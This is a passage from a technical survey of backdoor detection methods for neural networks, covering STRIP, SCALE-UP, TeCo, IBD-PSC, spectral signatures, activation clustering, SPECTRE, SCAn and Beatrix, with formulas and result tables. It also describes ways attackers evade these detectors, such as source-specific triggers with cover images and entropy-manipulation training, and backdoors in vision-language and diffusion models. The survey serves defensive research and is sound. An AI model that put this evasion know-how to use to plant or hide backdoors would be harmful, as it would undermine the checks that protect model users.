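The paper claims that a 1% false alarm rate always keeps the miss rate below 1%. The average miss rate, reported as 0.46%, is below 1%, but the rate for the MNIST square trigger is not. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the scores of clean and triggered images did not overlap. With the small CIFAR-10 trigger, the lowest clean score was 0.029 and the highest triggered score was 0.000000008. Finding no misses in 2,000 images is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.15%, but this bound applies only to that model and trigger.

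The misses on MNIST seem to come largely from the network, which had only two convolutional layers. When Gao and colleagues repeated the test with an eight-layer network, STRIP missed nothing at a 1% false alarm rate. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where STRIP had a miss rate of 0.6% on a two-layer network. They suggest that a larger network memorises the trigger more firmly and makes less certain predictions on blended clean images. Some misses are also harmless. Of ten triggered images that got past STRIP on the two-layer CIFAR-10 network, six no longer produced the target label.

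STRIP also worked against several attacks that are difficult for Neural Cleanse. When the trigger was a Hello Kitty picture covering the whole image at 70% transparency, STRIP narrowly separated the triggered images from the clean ones. The highest score for a triggered image was 0.0024, and the lowest for a clean image was 0.0035. When a CIFAR-10 model had ten triggers, one for each label, STRIP's worst miss rate was 0.1% at a false alarm rate of 0.5%. Unlike Neural Cleanse, STRIP doesn't compare labels with one another, so the other nine backdoors don't affect it.

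### Cost

Using one hundred copies requires one hundred extra predictions per input, but far fewer may be enough. On GTSRB, about ten copies fully separated the scores of clean and triggered images. The defender can't check this separation without triggered images, so Gao and colleagues suggest increasing $N$ until the standard deviation of the clean scores stops changing much.

With $N = 10$, making the copies took 0.1 ms and classifying them took 6.0 ms, so STRIP added 6.1 ms to an inference that normally takes 4.6 ms. The paper's figure of 1.32 times the original inference time covers only the added time. An input that has to wait for both the inference and the STRIP check takes about 2.3 times as long as before, unless the defender runs the copies in parallel. A customer who pays per query would pay for eleven queries instead of one.

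### Source-specific triggers and manipulated entropies

STRIP relies on the trigger overriding the rest of the image, so it may miss a trigger that works only on some classes. Gao and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 backdoor that made the model classify images from seven classes as "horse" 98.20% of the time but worked on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. To train such a backdoor, the attacker also stamps the trigger on images from the other classes and keeps their correct labels, so the model learns to rely on both the trigger and the object. Blending in another image disturbs the object, so the prediction may change even though the trigger is still visible.

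Triggered and clean images still had different score distributions in this test. A defender who had some triggered images could use the difference, but STRIP assumes that the defender has none. Gao and colleagues therefore concede that it is ineffective against source-specific triggers.

The STRIP paper also tests an attack designed to defeat its own method by training a model to give triggered and clean images similar entropies. The attacker poisons 600 training images as usual, then blends each one with ten random images and gives every blend a random label. The model learns to be unsure about a blended image even if it contains the trigger. The attack success rate was still 99.95%, and accuracy on clean images was 86.61%, about the same as before.

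Gao and colleagues reply that the defender would notice abnormal entropy scores on clean images. These scores no longer followed a normal distribution and were always above 3.0 bits, compared with an average of 1.11 for the ordinary backdoored model with the same trigger. The maximum is 3.32, so the model was close to guessing on every blend. This exposes the attack they tried, but random labels are a crude way to raise entropy. An attacker could choose the labels so that blends of triggered images score around 1 bit, as blends of clean ones normally do, and they didn't test that.

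### Tests by other researchers

STRIP performs worse in later comparisons, most of which come from papers that propose a rival method. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) reports that STRIP detected 96.32% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 but only 73.95% on GTSRB and 63.40% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Some of the images it missed had a faint trigger.

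The type of trigger matters more than the dataset. *SCALE-UP* (Junfeng Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that on CIFAR-10, STRIP had an AUC of 0.989 against a BadNets patch. Its AUC was no better than guessing against WaNet's warping (0.475) and ISSBA (0.498), which hides a different faint pattern in each image. STRIP needs the trigger to survive blending, and a solid patch stays recognisable while a slight warp or a faint pattern is easily lost.

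STRIP's results against the same attack can also differ widely. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.962 for STRIP against the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Xiaogeng Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.283, which means that triggered images usually had higher entropy than clean ones. Both papers used variants of an 18-layer residual network. On a set of larger photographs, the second paper reports 0.421 with one architecture and 0.944 with another, and concludes that STRIP's performance depends partly on the architecture. A single result for STRIP against a given attack is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on another model.

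*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) extended STRIP to text, where the perturbation replaces some of the words, and to audio. It reports average miss rates of 1.1% for text and 3.55% for audio at a false alarm rate of 3%. *STEP* also reports good results on audio for triggers that are the same in every recording, such as an added tone, with AUCs of at least 0.9997. But when *TIJO* (2023) tested the extended method on models that answer questions about images, with a backdoor that needs both a visual trigger and a trigger word, the method missed 67% of triggered inputs even at a false alarm rate of 10%.

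### Scaling pixels: SCALE-UP

Several later detectors also perturb the input and watch the output, as STRIP does, but change the input in other ways than blending. SCALE-UP multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping the results at the maximum brightness. It scores each image by the share of these copies that keep the original label, and flags images with high scores. It needs only the predicted label, so it also works on services that don't return probabilities. The basic version uses no clean images. A second version uses 100 clean images per class to correct for classes whose images tend to keep their label even without a trigger.

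Junfeng Guo and colleagues prove that a triggered image keeps the target label under scaling, but only for a simplified model of the network and as the number of poisoned training images approaches the number of clean ones. Attackers normally poison far fewer images, so the experiments are more informative. With a poisoning rate of 0.4%, the AUC was above 0.95 for triggered images that the model assigned to the target label. On CIFAR-10, the basic version had an AUC of 0.918 against WaNet and 0.945 against ISSBA, where STRIP did no better than chance. It was slightly worse than STRIP against the BadNets patch (0.971 against 0.989). The basic version slowed inference by about 5% when the model processed all the copies in one batch.

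Hou and colleagues point out that the cut-off at maximum brightness causes both false positives and false negatives. Black and white pixels don't change when multiplied, so a clean image mostly made of them keeps its label and looks suspicious. In a bright triggered image, the area around a white square trigger may also turn white, which makes the trigger disappear.

Another difficulty is that five copies allow only six possible scores. If more than 1% of clean inputs get the highest score, the detector can keep false alarms below 1% only by flagging nothing. This happened when *IDEA* (2026) adapted SCALE-UP to agents that operate graphical interfaces. With a threshold set from 1,000 clean examples, the detector never raised an alarm. Scaling also fails on audio models that normalise the volume of each recording, because normalisation cancels the scaling. In *STEP*, SCALE-UP's AUC was about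 0.5 against every attack.

### Corrupting the image or scaling the model: TeCo and IBD-PSC

TeCo, the method of Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues, applies 15 common kinds of image corruption, each at five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the lowest level at which the predicted label changes, or 6 if it never does. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers. A clean image's label tends to change at similar levels for all kinds of corruption, say 3, 3, 4 and 3 for four of them, which gives a standard deviation of 0.4. A trigger may withstand every level of some corruptions but fail at low levels of others, giving something like 6, 1, 6 and 2, with a standard deviation of 2.3.

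So TeCo only needs the trigger to fail in a different pattern from ordinary features, not to survive every perturbation. It needs neither probabilities nor clean images, and its average AUC was 0.943 across seven attacks, five datasets and four architectures. However, it can take up to 75 extra queries per image, and a defender without any data has to guess the threshold. A fixed threshold of 1 classified about 79% of images correctly. The expected pattern may also be reversed outside image classification. In *STEP*, TeCo's AUC was below 0.22 against six of seven audio attacks, so the triggered recordings usually had the more even results.

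IBD-PSC perturbs the model instead of the image. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which bring activations to a standard scale, multiply them by a learned number $\gamma$ and add another, $\beta$. Hou and colleagues multiply $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 1.5, starting with the last of these layers and working backwards until the altered network gets more than 60% of clean images wrong. They then make four more versions, each with one more layer altered than the one before. An image's score is the average probability that the five versions give to the label the original model predicted, and a score above 0.9 counts as suspicious. Parameters have no maximum value, so this avoids the brightness problem, but the defender needs the weights and about 100 clean images.

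Hou and colleagues compared all four methods on CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUC against five of the attacks they used.

| Attack | STRIP | TeCo | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.931 | 0.998 | 0.962 | 1.000 |
| Faint pattern blended over the image | 0.453 | 0.675 | 0.644 | 0.998 |
| Input-aware pattern | 0.962 | 0.909 | 0.967 | 0.983 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 0.469 | 0.923 | 0.672 | 0.984 |
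| Hidden pattern (ISSBA) | 0.364 | 0.901 | 0.942 | 1.000 |

SCALE-UP's score of 0.672 against WaNet is well below the 0.918 reported in its own paper. IBD-PSC's scores also come from its own authors, so they too may be lower when others test the method.

The detectors can also flag many clean images that really belong to the target class, which the AUC does not show. SCALE-UP flagged between 54% and 94% of them, depending on the attack, compared with 19% to 29% of clean images from other classes. IBD-PSC flagged fewer than 5% in five of eight attacks but 69% for WaNet. The theory behind IBD-PSC may explain this. Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, enough amplification makes a backdoored network assign the target label to any input. Clean images from other classes then change their label, while triggered images and genuine members of the target class keep theirs. If the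 target is the 30 km/h speed limit, the detector may reject many genuine 30 km/h signs.

False alarms were also high when other researchers ran these methods. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested TeCo and SCALE-UP against three attacks on vision transformers, the type of network that most current image encoders use. TeCo flagged between 40% and 62% of clean images, and SCALE-UP between 31% and 65%. *RPP* (2026) found that detection rates fall and false alarms rise when class sizes in the training set are very unequal. With balanced classes, IBD-PSC detected 99.4% of samples poisoned with BadNets patches, with 4.5% false alarms. At the most extreme imbalance, it detected only 51.7%, with 17.8% false alarms.

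## Finding poisoned data in activations: spectral signatures

A defender who trains the model can look for poisoned examples in the training data before anyone uses the trigger. Most of these examples have a label that doesn't match their content, such as a plane labelled as a bird, so the network can only predict the label from the trigger. Tran and colleagues therefore expected that training would amplify the network's response to the trigger and so separate the poisoned examples from the rest of their class in activation space. Their method looks for this separation. It fails on raw pixels, where a small trigger is hard to distinguish from the normal differences between images.

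### The algorithm

The defender first trains a network on the suspect data as if nothing were wrong with it. The next steps are repeated for each class:

1. Run every training example with that label through the network and record the activations of one layer.
2. Subtract the class's mean activation from each vector, and stack the centred vectors as the rows of a matrix $M$.
3. Find the top right singular vector $v$ of $M$, which is the direction in which the vectors vary most.
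4. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction.
5. Remove the $1.5\varepsilon$ examples with the highest scores, where $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples.

The defender then trains a new network from scratch on the remaining data. If $R(x_i)$ is the activation for example $x_i$ and $\hat{R}$ is the class mean, the score is

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\hat{R})\cdot v\big)^2$$

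The method removes the same number of examples from every class, without testing whether the class is poisoned, because the defender doesn't know which class is the target. On CIFAR-10, with an upper bound of 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes. These 3,750 images are about 7.5% of the training set, and at least 3,500 of them are clean.

The defender also has to choose a layer. Tran and colleagues say that several of the later layers worked. They report results for the second-to-last residual block because the method removed the most poisoned images there on average, but a defender can't choose a layer this way without knowing which images are poisoned.

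### How poison changes the covariance

The vector $v$ is also the top eigenvector of the class's covariance matrix, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction. The method works if poisoned examples add enough variance to turn $v$ towards them.

From here on, let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the class that is poisoned. Let $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ be the covariances of the clean and poisoned activations, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between their means. The mean of the whole class lies between the two, at a distance of $\varepsilon\|\Delta\|$ from the clean mean and $(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|$ from the poisoned one. The spread of the two means around it contributes

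$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon^2\,\Delta\Delta^\top + \varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon)^2\,\Delta\Delta^\top = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

Adding the variation within each group gives the covariance of the mixture:

$$\Sigma_F = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

The last term produces the spectral signature by adding a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ along the line joining the two means and none perpendicular to it.

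Tran and colleagues assume that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. They then prove that the groups are separable if

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Clean and poisoned examples are "separable" if, for some threshold on the projection onto $v$, less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples fall above it and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned examples fall below it. The required distance between the means rises from 7.7σ when 10% of the class is poisoned to 11σ at 5% and 24.5σ at 1%. An attacker who poisons fewer examples is therefore harder to catch, provided the backdoor still works.

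When 5% of the class is poisoned and the clean and poisoned means are 11σ apart, $v$ is within 25 degrees of $\Delta$, so the means are still at least 9.9σ apart when projected onto $v$. The clean mean is 0.5σ from the class mean, and the poisoned mean is about 9.4σ from it on the other side. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, says that at most 5% of a group can lie more than 4.47σ from its own mean. A threshold about 5σ from the class mean therefore has at most 5% of each group on the wrong side.

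The theorem doesn't quite guarantee that the algorithm removes all the poison. In a class of 5,000 images, 250 of them poisoned, it allows up to 237 clean images above the threshold. If those all scored higher than the poisoned images, removing the top 375 would remove only 138 of the 250. This is a very pessimistic case, since in a normal distribution fewer than one value in 100,000 lies at least 4.47σ from the mean.

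A second version of the theorem covers a finite sample instead of an idealised distribution. It requires a squared distance of $10\sigma^2/\varepsilon$ and on the order of $d\log n/\varepsilon$ examples, where $d$ is the length of the activation vector and $n$ is the number of examples. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) studied a similar CIFAR-10 network in which $d$ was 4,096. At a poisoning rate of 5%, $d/\varepsilon$ alone is about 82,000, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images. The theorem is therefore better seen as an explanation of why the method can work than as a guarantee for a real dataset.

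### When the top direction misses the poison

The condition in the theorem compares the distance between the means with the largest variance in any direction, because the variation the poison adds has to be large relative to the other variation within the class. Suppose the activations have two dimensions, and both groups have a variance of 1 along $\Delta$ and 3 along the other axis. If 5% of the class is poisoned, $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ is 0.0475.

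If the means are 6 apart, the total variance along $\Delta$ is 1 + 0.0475 × 36 = 2.71. This is less than the variance of 3 along the other axis, so the top direction is that other axis, where poisoned and clean examples have the same mean. The scores are then unrelated to whether an example is poisoned, and removing 7.5% of the class removes about 7.5% of the poisoned examples. The groups are still six standard deviations apart along $\Delta$. If both were normally distributed, a line halfway between them would misclassify only about 0.1% of each.

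If the means are 12 apart, the variance along $\Delta$ is 1 + 0.0475 × 144 = 7.84. The top direction is now $\Delta$, and the method finds the poison. The top direction switches to $\Delta$ at a distance of about 6.5, while the theorem requires 19, so the method can succeed at distances well below those where the theorem guarantees it.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues' measurements fit this account. For the bird class alone, the two largest singular values of the centred activations were 1,194 and 1,116. After they added planes with a one-pixel trigger to the class, the three largest were 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130. The poison had added a new top direction and moved the existing ones down a place, with their values nearly unchanged. When they added cars to the cat class, the top value rose from 1,017 to 1,884.

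The same measurements give a rough estimate of the distance between the means. The planes moved the mean activation of the bird class by 6.19. If there were 500 planes and 5,000 birds, as in the paper's plots, the distance between the two means was 11 times this shift, or 68. The top singular value for birds alone corresponds to a standard deviation of 1,194/√5,000 = 16.9, so the distance was about 4σ. The theorem requires 8.1σ at this poisoning rate, but the two groups' scores were still clearly separated.

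The main tests used 18 triggers (single pixels, X shapes and L shapes), each with 250 and with 500 poisoned images. The method removed every poisoned image in 20 of the 36 runs. The most it left was 57 out of 250, in a run where the network had learned the backdoor poorly, with an attack success rate of 74.2% before removal. All six runs that left seven or more poisoned images had attack success rates below 90% before removal, which suggests that a weakly learned trigger also leaves a weak signature.

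The remaining images were too few to rebuild the backdoor. In the run with 57 left, the attack succeeded 2.0% of the time after retraining, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. Across all 36 runs, the attack success rate was never more than 1.5 percentage points above the clean network's rate. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93.1%.

Natural variety within a class could interfere with the method, as the example with two axes suggests. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets". In some runs they poisoned this class with cars, and in others they poisoned the car class with pets. The method removed every poisoned image from the pets class in all eight runs, and left at most six in the car class.

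### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Bryant Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) look for two groups in each class instead of one direction. They reduce the activations of the last hidden layer to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent components. They then apply 2-means clustering, which places two centres and assigns each example to the nearer one.

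Because 2-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, the defender needs a way to tell whether one of them is poison. Bryant Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

- **Size.** Clean classes split fairly evenly, with 70/30 the most uneven split they saw. A class with 15% poison split 85/15. However, one class with about 30% poison split 71/29, which looks like an uneven clean class.
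- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two clusters fit the data. Clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11 and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33, so the ranges overlap.
- **Reclassification.** The defender retrains the network without one cluster and lets it classify the examples in that cluster. Clean examples mostly get their original label, while poisoned ones mostly get the label of the class they came from. The score is the ratio of the first count to the second. It was at least 3.5 for clean clusters and at most 0.13 for poisoned ones.

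Reclassification was the most reliable method but requires another round of training. It also reveals the poisoned examples' true class, so the defender can relabel them and continue training. On MNIST, this removed the backdoor in 14 passes over the relabelled examples, whereas training from scratch took 80 passes over the full dataset.

With 10% of each class poisoned, clustering activations correctly sorted 99.97% of MNIST images as poisoned or clean, compared with 58.6% for clustering raw pixels. Activation methods can also work on text. Clustering made no errors on film reviews in which the attacker had added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative.

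These tests used high poisoning rates, between 10% and 33% of the target class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) warns that subtler triggers, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10, don't separate well in activation space.

Like Tran and colleagues, Bryant Chen and colleagues tested a mixed class, combining 7s, 8s and 9s, and had almost no errors. They suggest that a network doesn't need to learn the differences between digits that share a label, but must learn to distinguish the target class from the class the poison came from. This may also explain the result for pets. The argument doesn't apply to clean-label attacks, where the poisoned images really belong to the target class.

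### SPECTRE: whitening the activations first

Hayase and colleagues found that ordinary variation often hides the poison in practice. To address this, they rescale the activations so that the clean examples vary equally in all directions, which is called whitening. Any direction with extra variance is then suspicious.

If $\hat{\mu}$ and $\hat{\Sigma}$ are estimates of the mean and covariance of the clean examples, the whitened activation is

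$$\tilde{h} = \hat{\Sigma}^{-1/2}(h-\hat{\mu})$$

In the example with two axes and means 6 apart, whitening divides the second axis by √3, which lowers its variance from 3 to 1. The clean variance along $\Delta$ is already 1, so the total variance along $\Delta$ stays at 2.71. $\Delta$ is now the top direction, so the scores can be used to identify the poisoned examples.

The defender has to estimate the clean covariance from data that include the poison. If the defender used the ordinary covariance of the whole class, whitening would also remove the extra variance that the poison adds. Every direction would then have a variance of 1, so none would stand out. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, designed to give nearly the right covariance even when a small share of the data is arbitrary.

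The full procedure has four steps:

1. Project the activations onto the top $k$ singular directions of the class.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean examples with the robust estimator.
3. Whiten all the activations with these estimates.
4. Score each example and remove the $1.5\varepsilon$ with the highest scores.

The projection is necessary because the robust estimator needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples, which is billions for 4,096 dimensions and a poisoning rate of 5%. Even after projection to $k = 50$ dimensions, it needs about a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so the estimator's guarantee doesn't cover a class of 5,000 images. The guarantee also assumes that clean activations are normally distributed. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* later gave a theoretical justification for using SPECTRE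 against backdoors, but only in a simplified setting.

No single value of $k$ works for every attack, since one attack required $k$ to be at most 55 and another at least 85. If $k$ is too small, the projection may discard the direction that contains the poison, and if it is too large, the estimator must handle directions in which clean data are poorly behaved. SPECTRE tries a range of values and removes the suspects for each. It then whitens all the data using the covariance of the remaining examples, and keeps the $k$ that gives the highest average score. Running this search on every class also identifies the target, because poisoned classes have higher average scores. The search identified the right class for every attack with a success rate above 33%.

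The score in step 4 is a compromise between two simpler ones. The squared length of $\tilde{h}$ treats all directions equally, so a weak signature gets lost among them. The squared projection onto the top direction ignores the rest, so it can miss poison that is spread over several directions. SPECTRE uses

$$\tau = \frac{\tilde{h}^\top Q\,\tilde{h}}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde{\Sigma}-I)}{\|\tilde{\Sigma}\|_2-1}\right)$$

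where $\tilde{\Sigma}$ is the covariance of the whitened data and $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\alpha = 0$ this is the squared length divided by $k$, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches the squared projection. Hayase and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 4. The top direction then counts $e^4$, or about 55, times as much as a direction with a variance of 1, and other directions with extra variance count for something in between.

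The tests used CIFAR-10, with trucks labelled as deer. In some attacks, each poisoned training image contained only one of several trigger pixels, and the attacker used all of them together at test time. This spreads the signature over several directions. The table gives the attack success rate (%) after retraining.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
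|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2 | 0.4 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 0.1 |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7 | 83.4 | 84.2 | 0.0 |
| Three pixels, one per training image | 500 | 99.0 | 97.0 | 96.3 | 0.0 |
| Faint stripes | 500 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 98.7 | 0.4 |

With 125 poisoned images, the spectral signatures defense made the attack more successful because it removed clean deer images and left the poisoned ones, which raised the poisoned share of the class. The defense's failure with 250 poisoned images contrasts with Tran and colleagues' results for the same number, perhaps because many of their triggers were larger than a pixel.

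The clustering column is not a fair test of activation clustering. Hayase and colleagues specified which cluster the method should use but removed only a random selection from it, to keep the number of removed images equal. The comparison with spectral signatures is more direct, since both methods remove the examples with the highest scores.

Whitening and robust estimation both helped SPECTRE remove poisoned images. With a one-pixel trigger and 250 poisoned images, it removed 249. It removed 203 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance instead of a robust estimate, and 131 without whitening. With 125 poisoned images, it removed 124, 51 and 0, respectively.

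SPECTRE also removed all the poison in the clean-label attacks in Hayase and colleagues' main comparison. In one of these attacks, the attacker distorted photographs of deer to make them hard to recognise and stamped a small pattern on each corner. Spectral signatures removed every poisoned image when there were 250, but only one when there were 125.

### SCAn: comparing variation across classes

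*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows that an attacker can make poisoned activations resemble clean ones by using a source-specific trigger. In an ordinary attack, the trigger dominates the activations. When the researchers put such a trigger on images that belonged to no class, the network assigned the target label to at least 98.7% of them. To weaken this dominance, the attacker adds correctly labelled "cover" images that contain the trigger, as Gao and colleagues did in their source-specific test of STRIP. With 2.1% of a German traffic sign training set altered, including 0.1% for cover images, the trigger worked on 97% of signs from the source class and 12.1% of other signs.

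Their detector, SCAn, uses other classes to learn what normal variation looks like. It models an activation as

$$r = \mu_t + e$$

where $\mu_t$ is the centre of class $t$ and $e$ is variation, such as lighting or pose, that has the same distribution in every class. SCAn estimates the covariance $S$ of this variation from a small clean dataset. A poisoned class should have two centres, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, with the same variation around each. For each class, SCAn divides the activations into two groups and calculates

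$$J_t = \sum_r \Big[(r-\mu_t)^\top S^{-1}(r-\mu_t) - (r-\mu_j)^\top S^{-1}(r-\mu_j)\Big]$$

where $\mu_j$ is the centre of the group that $r$ belongs to. This measures how much better two centres fit than one. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ has the same effect as whitening in SPECTRE, but $S$ comes from clean examples of many classes instead of a robust estimate for one suspect class. Two centres tend to fit better than one even in a clean class, so SCAn compares the classes with one another. It uses the same median-based index as Neural Cleanse but a higher cut-off, $e^2$ or about 7.4.

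At a threshold that detected 95% of the infected classes, the false alarm rates on traffic signs were as follows:

| Attack | SCAn | Activation clustering | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trigger | 0% | 0% | 9.4% |
| Source-specific trigger with cover images | 0.15% | 77.5% | 95.3% |

Tang and colleagues say spectral signatures also fails against their attack, but they give no figures. They describe the method as a special case of activation clustering, which is inaccurate because spectral signatures ranks examples along one direction and forms no clusters.

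SCAn needs clean data, though not much. It still detected the target class when the clean set was 0.3% of the size of the full dataset, and when up to 17% of the clean set was poisoned. It needs more clean data when there are several targets. With a clean set of 1%, it started to miss infected classes when there were eight or more triggers, each with its own target. SCAn also needs enough triggered inputs to work with. When it checks inputs one at a time during use, it becomes reliable only after about 50 triggered images have arrived.

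### Beatrix: correlations between channels

All the methods so far depend on a difference between the mean activations of poisoned and clean examples. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* that this difference becomes much less useful when the trigger varies from image to image. They also found that about 60% of the features in a network with such a backdoor were not normally distributed, contrary to SCAn's model.

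Two groups of images can have the same mean activations but differ in how those activations vary together. Suppose two channels are both on or both off in clean images, while exactly one of them is on in triggered images. If each channel is on half the time in both groups, the means are equal, but the average product of the two channels is 0.5 for clean images and 0 for triggered ones.

Beatrix measures such products with a Gram matrix. If $v$ now holds a layer's activations, with one row per channel and one column per position in the image, the matrix is

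$$G^p = \big(v^p (v^p)^\top\big)^{1/p}$$

where the powers apply to each entry. With $p = 1$, each entry shows how strongly two channels are active in the same places. Higher values of $p$ give more weight to strong activations. Ma and colleagues use the first four orders in most experiments, so a layer with 64 channels gives 8,320 numbers per image.

For each of these numbers, Beatrix takes the median over clean images of the predicted class and allows a range of ten median absolute deviations on either side. The image's score is the average amount by which its numbers fall outside their ranges. As in STRIP, the defender uses clean images to set the threshold. To find the target class, Beatrix then tests whether the flagged and unflagged images in each class come from the same distribution, using a kernel test that doesn't assume the distributions have a particular shape.

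The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for identifying infected classes. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flagged classes that are infected.

| Dataset and trigger | Activation clustering | SCAn | Beatrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, fixed | 92.5 | 96.2 | 96.8 |
| Traffic signs, varies by image | 11.1 | 36.9 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-10, fixed | 79.1 | 91.4 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR-10, varies by image | 42.1 | 47.1 | 90.9 |

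The advantage is large only where the trigger varies, which supports Ma and colleagues' explanation. The comparison omits SPECTRE, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires the Gram matrix and how much whitening alone would achieve.

Beatrix used 30 clean images per class in these tests and could still identify the target with eight. It did less well on text. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it detected 89.8% of comments whose letters the attacker had replaced with lookalikes, but 75.2% of those where the trigger was a sentence written by a language model to follow the comment. On the activations of two backdoored image encoders, including a CLIP encoder, its detection rate was at least 99.8% at a false alarm rate of 1%. The encoder test still relied on a class, even though encoders don't output labels, because the attacker's target was a particular kind of traffic sign.

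### Data, labels and latent separability

Like spectral signatures, SPECTRE needs the training set and a bound on the number of poisoned examples. If the defender sets the bound too low, at 50 poisoned images for a class that has 250, the method removes 75 images and leaves at least 175 poisoned ones. If the defender sets it too high, at 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 class, the method discards 30% of the data. Activation clustering also needs the training set, but it needs a bound only if the defender uses the size test. SCAn and Beatrix need clean examples instead of a bound, and Beatrix can work without the training set.

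All five methods also need class labels, because a covariance, a pair of clusters or a range of normal values is informative only when the clean examples have something in common, in this case their class.

Each method assumes a different form of latent separability. Spectral signatures requires the means of the clean and poisoned examples to be far apart compared with the largest variation in the class. SPECTRE only requires the distance between the means to be large compared with the variation along the line connecting them. Beatrix can work even when the means are equal, if the correlations differ. Methods with weaker assumptions catch more attacks, but each still fails if training makes poisoned examples look normal by the measure it uses.

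The separation between poisoned and clean activations can also depend on the network's initial weights. *Just Rotate it* (2022), which uses an object's rotation as the trigger, reports separation in some training runs but not in others. Attackers can also aim for low outlier scores. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack Against Quantum Neural Networks* (2026), triggers tailored to each image had a spectral outlier score of 0.101 on MNIST, compared with 0.122 for a clean reference sample and 0.205 for BadNets.

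## What is lost when a model has no classes

Neural Cleanse, STRIP and spectral signatures all depend on a classifier's list of labels. Neural Cleanse tries each label as a possible target and compares the results. STRIP measures how the model spreads its probability over the labels, and the spectral signatures method sorts the training data by label. A model that writes text, generates images or returns a vector has no labels, so each method loses the step that uses them.

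### Targets that are not labels

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, describe a backdoor as a pair of functions. One, $t$, adds the trigger to an input, and the other, $r$, turns the correct output into the one the attacker wants. The attack success rate is then

$$\Pr\big[F(t(x)) = r(y)\big]$$

where $F$ is the model and $y$ is the correct output for $x$. In most attacks on classifiers, $r$ returns the same label whatever $y$ is, which they call a static target. A dynamic target depends on $y$. In their example, a model describes a piece of code in words, and the backdoor puts "This method is thread safe" in front of whatever description the model would have given.

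Two benchmarks show how varied the targets can be. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) covers vision-language models such as LLaVA. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in a series of small steps, often guided by a written prompt. When the attacked model is an encoder, the target can be an output vector, also called an embedding. *Meta-Research on Backdoors* describes triggered inputs collapsing towards the attacker's target in embedding space.

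| Target | Example | What triggered outputs share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence or image | The model refuses every request in the same words | Everything |
| Inserted phrase | An advertisement follows a normal answer | The phrase |
| Changed object | A prompt for a dog produces a cat | The cat |
| Style | Every picture looks like a Picasso | The look, but not the content |
| Image patch | A logo appears in the corner | One part of the picture |
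| Jailbreak | The model follows harmful instructions | Compliance, but no particular words |
| Embedding | The encoder returns nearly the same vector for every image | The whole vector |

Some of the outputs that attackers aim for also occur in models without a backdoor. In *BackdoorVLM*, a LLaVA model without a backdoor followed 35.6% of the harmful instructions, but it never produced the attacker's fixed refusal. A single harmful answer is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor.

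### Neural Cleanse: nothing to go through and nothing to compare

The loss in Neural Cleanse contains the suspected label $y_t$, so the defender must choose a target before starting the search. With ten labels, the defender can easily try them all.

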